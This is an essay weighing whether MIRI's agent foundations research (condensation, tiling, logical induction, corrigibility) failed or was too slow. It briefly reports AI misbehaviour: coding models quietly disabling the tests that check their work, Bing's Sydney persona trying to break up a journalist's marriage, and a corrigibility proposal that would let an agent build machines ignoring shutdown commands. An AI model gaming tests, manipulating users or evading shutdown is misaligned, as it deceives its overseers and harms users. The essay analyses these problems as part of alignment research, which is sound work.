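Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same questions correspond. Someone who knows a variable in one of them, and everything above it, can work out its counterpart in the other. A weaker version of the theorem covers nearly perfect condensations.

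But many problems have no perfect condensation. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and the possible questions are how each coin landed and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain only 2 bits. No two answers share any information, however, so a shared notebook would only increase the number of bits needed to answer a single question. With separate notebooks, answering all three questions takes 3 bits.

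Demski also notes that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, that it depends on the rather artificial assumption that visitors ask several questions at once, and that Eisenstat has worked through only some examples. One reader of the review complained that mathematical frameworks for alignment tend to be very general, need questionable assumptions to prove anything, and leave out something crucial, such as the amount of computation required. The complaint applies fairly to condensation as it stands, since nobody has shown that a trained neural network organises its information in anything like the way the theory describes.

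Even so, Demski said in early 2026 that most of his hope rested on it. He thinks a good theory of concepts might make it possible to define agency or corrigibility in terms that still make sense when an AI changes its whole picture of the world. It also bears on the aim in MIRI's 2017 programme of developing AI whose thinking people could read. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski points out that a condensed representation lets someone answer a typical question by looking at a small part of it.

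Other researchers could build on the theory quickly because Eisenstat had published it, whereas nobody could build on Soares's unpublished solution to the tiling problem. By March 2026, participants in a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad had connected Eisenstat's theory to "natural latents", a similar theory by John Wentworth. In *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, they prove that Wentworth's main agreement result is a special case of Eisenstat's.

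### Tiling is still slow

Progress on tiling itself has been more modest. Researchers have a simple result for updateless decision theory, in which an agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. But the result applies only if the agent can work out what its successor will do, in which case it has little need to trust the successor. Eisenstat has a limited result for agents that use logical induction. In late 2024, Demski hoped he was close to combining logical induction with updateless decision theory. Many earlier attempts to do so had failed.

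In his 2024 paper for ILIAD, he treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects. In his 2025 paper, any action can have some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking. This is more realistic, but he calls it an incremental improvement. According to MATS, he wants to model human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and AI as another, and ask when the first should trust the second.

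Demski himself told donors that slow progress was the biggest problem with his research, and that work this abstract often takes decades to become useful. He also thought that AI might soon speed up the research, though perhaps too late.

### Can AI make the theory fast enough?

In 2024 one supporter of the team argued that its research should be ready for when AI could help with it, and that time seems to have come. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. It spent less than $2,000 on each, although Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried. That October, Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* described OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a famous open question about which problems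 computers can solve even approximately.

Kosoy and Pathak have used such models on agent foundations. They spent a few months discussing their problem with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. They mostly proved the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound themselves, with some help finding earlier literature. Then they gave GPT-6 Astra their notes, and it improved the bound to √T. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs, which Kosoy and Pathak revised over several rounds.

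This is a real contribution to the mathematics, and √T is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. But the model had an unusually clear target. Kosoy had already shown that a learner with unlimited computing time could reach √T, and people had chosen the definition of regret, the special case and the first version of the algorithm.

Many researchers think those choices are the hard part. MIRI wrote in 2020, before AI could prove such theorems, that "using the wrong lenses" or lacking a simple way to test an intuition often held up progress. The history of the theory supports this. Logical induction became possible once Garrabrant and his colleagues found the right standard for a reasoner to meet, while work on corrigibility has stalled partly because nobody knows exactly what to require of a corrigible agent.

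The same point comes up in mathematics generally. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) discusses First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, whose creators argue that most research is working out what the question is. AFFINE's organisers expect AI to keep getting better at well-specified problems, and they expect progress on alignment to depend on people who can find the right problems. They run a seminar that teaches this skill, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also warn that people find it hard to judge work they could not do themselves. Even if a computer can check a proof that some agent is corrigible, people still have to judge whether the definition of "corrigible" is the one they need.

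Still, proving what a definition implies is part of finding a good one. The indifference formula for corrigibility looked good until Soares and his colleagues worked out that it would let an agent build machines that ignore shutdown commands. An AI that found such flaws in an afternoon would let researchers reject bad definitions much sooner. Demski seems to have noticed a change in his own work, as the AFFINE organisers quote him as saying that with Claude 4.8 he can "just keep going and keep making progress".

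How much time AI saves depends on how researchers divide their work. Suppose they spend 40% of their time proving things and 60% finding definitions, and AI makes the proofs ten times faster. Ten years of work then takes 6.4 years. If AI also halves the time needed to find definitions, the same work takes 3.4 years.

AGI may also arrive sooner, because the same models can help companies build it. Suppose that without AI's help the theory would take ten more years and AGI nine, so the theory would be a year late. If AI speeds up only the proofs but halves the time to AGI, the theory takes 6.4 years and AGI takes 4.5, so the theory is almost two years late. If AI helps with the definitions too, the theory is ready about a year before AGI.

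## Do the changes of course show that the theory failed, or that it was too slow?

Faster research helps only if the theory is worth finishing. MIRI's changes of course might mean that agent foundations was misconceived, so that even a complete theory would not help anyone align a real AI system. The theory might have been sound but too slow to develop in the time left. MIRI might also have carried out the work badly, or alignment might be so hard that any approach would have stalled. Soares left three similar explanations open for the 2017 programme, and outsiders cannot choose between them without seeing the work. Outsiders are better able to judge agent foundations, because MIRI published much of it and other people have continued it.

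### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Facts that fit | Facts that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theory was misconceived | Correct theorems that never connect with real AI, and problems that stay vague | No formula for corrigibility; no practical use for logical induction | Other researchers are still getting new results |
| It was sound but too slow | Steady results, and leaders who leave because of the deadline | MIRI's stated reasons in 2020 and 2024 | MIRI wants a long halt but would not sponsor the theory |
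| MIRI executed it badly | Delays, management trouble and faster progress elsewhere | Few managers; secrecy between colleagues | Work on tiling is still slow outside MIRI |
| Alignment is too hard for anyone | Rival approaches that stall too | No method that researchers agree will work on superhuman AI | Developers have made openly hostile chatbots rare |

Some of the best-known facts fit all four explanations. MIRI would have failed to find a formula for corrigibility if utility functions were the wrong tool, if the search needed another ten years, if a small team had looked in the wrong places, or if nobody could solve the problem at present. The drop in MIRI's grades for its published theory also fits all four.

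Different parts of the theory may also need different explanations. Garrabrant and his colleagues found a standard for reasoning about unproved mathematics and proved that an algorithm meets it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their whole approach was confused. In corrigibility, Elliott Thornley made some progress by dropping the single utility function that the 2015 formulas relied on, so the problem there looks more like a wrong assumption than a lack of time.

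### How little a change of course proves

Leaders abandon research for many reasons, so their decision to abandon it is weak evidence about whether it was right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaders eventually abandon 90 of 100 misconceived theories and 80 of 100 that are sound but slow. Of the 170 abandoned theories, 90, or about 53%, are misconceived. Someone who started with even odds that a theory was misconceived should hardly change their mind on learning that it was abandoned.

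MIRI changed course several times, but its decisions were not independent. Soares and Yudkowsky were central to all of them and worried about the deadline throughout. The 2020 decision was also about a different programme. Three independent decisions of this kind would raise the probability that the theory failed from 50% to about 59%, so MIRI's decisions should raise it by less.

The reasons leaders give for a decision can be better evidence than the decision itself. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it was increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment "in time", and hoped for a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward". It did not say there that its theorists had been asking the wrong questions.

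MIRI has admitted basic errors before. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI recalled that Yudkowsky had been "completely wrong" to think that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and said that it should drop any belief that proved mistaken. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leaders of a misconceived theory publicly admit the mistake 40% of the time, while the leaders of a sound one never make such an admission. If no admission comes, a 50% probability that the theory was misconceived falls to about 38%. On these assumptions, MIRI's silence is stronger evidence that the theory was sound than its departure is that the theory was misconceived.

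MIRI gave its reasons while parting with colleagues it respected, and few employers would call the work a mistake at such a time. Leaders who think a theory is wrong may also find it easier to say that there wasn't enough time. MIRI's stated reasons are therefore only weak evidence that the theory was too slow rather than wrong.

### The case that the theory was misconceived

The most specific criticism of the theory's content comes from a commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion about whether mathematicians should move into alignment. The commenter thinks many of the theory's problems are either badly defined or too hard to make progress on. In computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, most problems are intractable because programs are so varied, so researchers make progress by working where there is more structure. Agent foundations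 has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, as in the work on tiling.

The badly defined problems include counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, for example if 7 were even. An agent that knows its own program has to evaluate a claim like this whenever it considers an action the program will not take, as in the five-and-ten problem. Theorists have no case where 7 is even to examine, so they first have to decide what properties a good answer should have, and that takes philosophical progress.

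A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these problems agreed with the commenter, and neither said that progress was impossible. The commenter thought that researchers need to state the problems in a form that is solvable and still matters for AI. Garrabrant and his colleagues found a solvable form of the problem of logical uncertainty. It is harder to show that this form matters for AI, since nobody has used logical induction to make an AI system safer.

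Another critic accepted that Garrabrant's research was impressive but expected it to be of little use, because it does not deal with machine learning as practised. The critic compared it to formal logic, which many people in the last century wrongly expected to be central to AI. Someone replied that Garrabrant's later work might help explain how competing drives inside a trained system settle on an action. Both views are guesses about future usefulness, but the history of logic shows that a field can produce excellent mathematics for decades without helping the engineers it was meant to help.

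MIRI's picture of an ideal agent may also be wrong. Much of its early theory describes an agent that maximises a utility function. A standard argument for this picture is that anyone whose choices don't fit this description can be led into a series of trades that leaves them poorer. However, the survey *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* points out that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if one can choose the function afterwards. For example, a function could award one point for doing exactly what the agent did and nothing for anything else. The argument therefore does not show that a powerful AI will pursue a goal in the dangerous sense, although the survey adds that there are strong intuitive reasons to expect this.

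*IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for still sounding as if they think in terms of utility functions and a sudden leap in AI abilities, even though they have tried to broaden their argument. If trained AI systems are not much like utility maximisers, theorems about utility maximisers may be true but irrelevant to those systems.

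This is a good objection to the early theory but a weaker one to later work. In 2020 Abram Demski wrote "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", which MIRI included among that year's highlights. Demski thought it reflected an important change of perspective within agent foundations. Dropping a central assumption may mean that a field started in the wrong place, but it is also what a healthy field should do. The 2018–19 survey treats the basic question as real and describes agents that are part of their environment as "poorly-understood".

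### Supporters of other theories

Some people agree with MIRI's leaders about MIRI's theory but not about theory in general. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that MIRI's decision should count against less popular approaches to AI safety, because MIRI had a good record, was the first to fund such research, and had plenty of money to continue. The person replying agreed that the work MIRI used to fund probably wouldn't produce many useful results. But they were optimistic about four other lines of research, and thought that Soares and Yudkowsky had paid attention to only one of them:

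- Natural abstractions is the idea that different minds studying the same world will form many of the same concepts.
- Singular learning theory uses geometry to study which solutions a neural network settles on as it learns.
- Computational mechanics studies what a system must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible.
- Incomplete preferences is the approach to shutdown that Thornley developed.

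The first three are closer to trained neural networks than most of MIRI's theory is, so experiments can test some of their claims. This advantage supports a narrower version of the view that MIRI's theory was misconceived, which is that MIRI was right to want foundations but started too far from the systems people were going to build.

MIRI's theory is not very sharply divided from its rivals, however. Sam Eisenstat developed condensation after years on MIRI's theory team, and other researchers have proved that condensation includes the main agreement result of John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. "Corrigibility" (2015) had already suggested that a solution might have to give up ordinary utility maximisation, as Thornley later did. Anyone optimistic about these two lines of research has some reason to think that MIRI's earlier work was heading in a useful direction.

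### The case that it was sound but slow

In 2025, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien told potential donors that the theory team was a "slam dunk at the time". Speaking for himself, he added that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency across AI.

Sabien described the later "research push", which he said had produced essentially nothing, as an ambitious project in which many people worked on a speculative idea. He probably meant the 2017 programme, which MIRI's 2024 strategy update also calls a "research push", although MIRI was scaling it back by the end of 2020. A branch of the programme survived, but it had only three full-time staff in 2023, too few to match his description. He could also have meant an unpublished project from the years in between. In any case, he was not talking about agent foundations, so his remark should not count against the theory.

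Sabien is right that the theory gave people ideas they still use. Researchers who have never read a proof about logical inductors talk about mesa-optimizers and corrigibility. But this shows that the theory helped people describe the problem, whereas MIRI wanted it to help them solve it. The words "at the time" are also consistent with the view that the team was a good investment in 2016 and a poor one in 2024.

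Results since the team left MIRI are better evidence of whether the theory failed or was too slow. Eisenstat proved his theorem about shared concepts, and Vanessa Kosoy's theory gained an efficient algorithm for a special case after six years of work. Researchers can keep proving things about a hopeless theory, but these two results address weaknesses that critics had identified. Eisenstat's work on condensation concerns whether people could recognise an AI's concepts, and Kosoy's algorithm moves her theory a little closer to something a computer can run.

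To claim that the theory was too slow, one needs some idea of how much work remained. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on it at MIRI, gives a rough, pessimistic estimate in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. He thinks that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to a solution. Reaching that total would take another forty years at the average pace of those decades. In 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

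If his estimate is about right, the distinction between a slow theory and a failed one matters less in practice. More money or a short pause might be enough to save a theory that would take fifteen years to finish when ten are left. But a theory that would take a century is of no use to the people who have to align the first AGI, even if all its theorems are correct. MIRI's statements do not show which of these its leaders had in mind, though their interest in making people more intelligent before anyone returns to the problem suggests something closer to a century.

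### The case that MIRI was to blame

A defender of the theory can point to many things MIRI did badly or could not do. Because of its secrecy, its work received less criticism, and its engineers had too few managers. After the theory team began to work remotely, its membership changed and it had logistical problems, and one staff member admitted that its research had "stuttered a bit". MIRI also struggled to recruit people who could understand a leader's idea and develop it without constant correction.

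In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, even a reader who liked the new strategy conceded that MIRI had produced relatively little for a group with its resources and talent. Sabien drew similar lessons from inside MIRI, telling donors that projects can succeed only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owns them, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. By those standards, the theory team was much more likely to succeed than the 2017 programme.

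MIRI also had limited success in sharing the problem with mathematicians. In the early 2010s it presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to divide it into pieces that outsiders would enjoy. In 2026 someone who remembered this asked whether the strategy had ever drawn in anyone who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Benson-Tilsen thinks that pointing people to the parts that matter isn't useful, because hardly anyone is willing to keep a large question open for years without settling for an easier one. He admitted that he might be deluded. If he is right, MIRI had limited success because the problem is hard, and better teaching would not have helped much.

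The theorists' departure from MIRI is a rough test of whether its management was the main obstacle. They now choose their own problems and publish freely, so if management was the main obstacle, their work should have sped up. Condensation fits this prediction, but tiling doesn't, since Demski still calls slow progress the biggest weakness of his research, even with open meetings and students. The test is weak because the researchers also lost their secure salaries and gained help from much better AI, but it gives little support to the idea that poor management explains most of what happened.

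### The case that any approach would have stalled

MIRI's leaders lean towards this explanation. In January 2024 MIRI wrote that nobody, "including at MIRI", had made much progress compared with what was required. It thought most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or was assuming them away.

Vaniver (2025), discussing a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writes that MIRI objects to most other approaches because they are "concrete solutions to abstract problems". Someone who misunderstands a problem can keep producing fixes that work without getting closer to solving it. People have learned a great deal about how to build AI, but Vaniver thinks they have made no progress on alignment as an abstract problem.

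This would explain why MIRI's theory, its engineering programme and other people's proposals all disappointed its leaders. But the leaders decide what counts as a core difficulty partly by using the theory whose value is in question. Suppose an experimenter trains a model to behave well in situations that did not occur in training. Christiano might call this progress, while Yudkowsky might say that the model is still too weak for the real problem to appear. The claim that every approach has stalled therefore depends on already accepting much of MIRI's view.

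The field's small size is another reason for doubt. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that a small group's failure is weak evidence about whether a problem can be solved. His point applies to all of alignment theory, which has probably never employed as many people as one large university mathematics department.

### Did deep learning change MIRI's mind?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), the critical review that Vaniver was discussing, Clara Collier argues that MIRI settled its views between about 2005 and 2008, and that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed" since, even though AI has changed. She writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky argued that a hand-written AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. He now argues that developers "grow" AI systems through training and so cannot choose their values. In both cases he concludes that the AI will want something alien and deadly.

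Collier argues that if superintelligence is dangerous whatever its design, the book has no reason to spend a chapter on how developers train current models. If current models do matter, then in her view it also matters that they learn from human writing and mostly behave acceptably. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The same criticism would apply to a theory of agents that no discovery about real AI could count against.

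Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He accepts, as Sabien also told donors, that the argument does not depend on the type of system. He says the book discusses current models because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand about what they build. He also disputes Collier's history, recalling the old argument as being that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would arrive at them.

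Collier and Harms disagree most about whether experience with weaker systems will be enough. Collier thinks that if AI improves gradually, people will get more than one chance to align it. Harms compares the situation to deflecting a newly detected asteroid. Engineers have learned many relevant things from earlier space missions, but they still have only one real chance to deflect it. He thinks Yudkowsky regards current alignment work as insufficient, not irrelevant.

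In the comments on his post, Collier conceded that she had overstated the role of runaway self-improvement. She still thought the certainty expressed in the book was justified only if there was a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones. She would have accepted the weaker claim that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. The two sides therefore disagree less about the danger than either article's title suggests, and Collier's best point is about MIRI's confidence.

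Another reader of the review argued that MIRI's reasoning had changed even though its conclusion had not. At first the main problems were how an AI could keep its goals as it learned to think better, and how to prevent errors when it searched an enormous range of ideas. Enough understanding and careful design would solve these problems, and agent foundations was meant to supply the understanding. Deep learning added another problem, because developers who train a network don't choose its goals. According to this reader, that made Yudkowsky more pessimistic about alignment.

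This is a fair answer to Collier, but it is awkward for the theory. Agent foundations was most promising for people who would design a mind deliberately, and by the 2020s the leading companies were not doing that. MIRI saw the difficulty early, and tried with its 2017 programme to make deliberate design possible again. When the programme failed, the theory lost its most direct way of being put into practice. The same facts allow one to call the theory misconceived, because it suited a kind of AI that nobody was building, or too slow, because the other kind arrived first.

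### Were the experimenters right?

MIRI never said that its retreat vindicated the researchers who ran experiments on real models while MIRI proved theorems. In December 2020, it wrote that its doubts about its own recent research had not made it any less pessimistic about the alternatives, and that its next projects would probably not resemble the research that was popular elsewhere.

MIRI's leaders could have lost confidence in their own approach without gaining any in experimental work. Suppose, for illustration, that they once gave their approach a 5% chance of success and experimental work 1%, and then cut the first figure to 2%. They would have good reason to look for something better, but they would still rank their own approach higher. MIRI published no such figures, so its retreat does not show how it ranked the two.

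The failure of the 2017 programme does make experimental work more relevant. If nobody has a workable replacement for gradient descent, the first AGI is more likely to be a trained network, and methods for studying and correcting trained networks are more likely to apply to it. That doesn't mean the methods will work. Vaniver points out that the book calls people who study the insides of neural networks heroes, but also warns that someone who can see an AI thinking about something harmful may still not know how to build one that doesn't.

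Experimental work has to be judged by its own results, and Collier and Harms interpret those results differently. Collier recalls Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage and produced a jealous rant when that failed. She thinks current techniques deal with this problem reasonably well, because such open hostility was very rare in 2025 even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Harms replies that there are other signs of failure, such as chatbots that contribute to users' psychosis and coding models that quietly disable the tests meant to check their work. He denies that anyone has solved alignment even for current models, and has offered to bet on what a survey of alignment researchers would find.

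The improvement since Sydney is encouraging for Christiano's view that people can train good behaviour without a formula for it. The remaining failures are closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. Neither settles what will happen when an AI is much more capable than the people who train it, the case MIRI cares about most. Collier herself agrees that people should not expect techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 to work on far more capable ones.

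### Two leaders and their private evidence

Soares and Yudkowsky helped choose the 2017 programme, judged that it had failed, and had access to the work that would show why. They also set up the theory team and later lost hope in it. An outsider who relies on MIRI's assessment therefore relies largely on the judgement of two people.

MIRI's judgement that the research had failed deserves to be taken seriously. Its leaders had run the project for years and knew the research better than any reviewer. They could have reported slow progress for several more years, and because donors were still giving generously in 2020, MIRI was under no obvious pressure to admit failure.

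But they used the same judgement to choose the projects. If they were poor judges of which ideas were promising in 2017, they may have been poor judges in 2020 and 2024 too, and could have abandoned something good. The loss of hope at MIRI was also mostly among its leaders. In 2023 Rob Bensinger thought that other MIRI researchers were more hopeful about some of the technical work, and Harms wrote in 2025 that he and some others at MIRI were more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

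How much weight the leaders' verdict deserves depends on which research it concerns. Anyone who knows the mathematics can read the papers on logical induction and corrigibility and give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with Soares. In the exchange about other theories, the person who defended them likewise told the other commenter to argue for MIRI's position instead of citing MIRI as an authority. Nobody outside MIRI can assess the private 2017 programme this way. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative" of its research as a whole, so outsiders cannot safely judge the private work by the published papers.

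MIRI's unexplained failures may also affect what other people try. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people are afraid to propose unusual ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried something similar, failed, and either not bothered to write it up or kept it secret. Without a published account of which ideas failed, they may give up on ideas that MIRI never tried.
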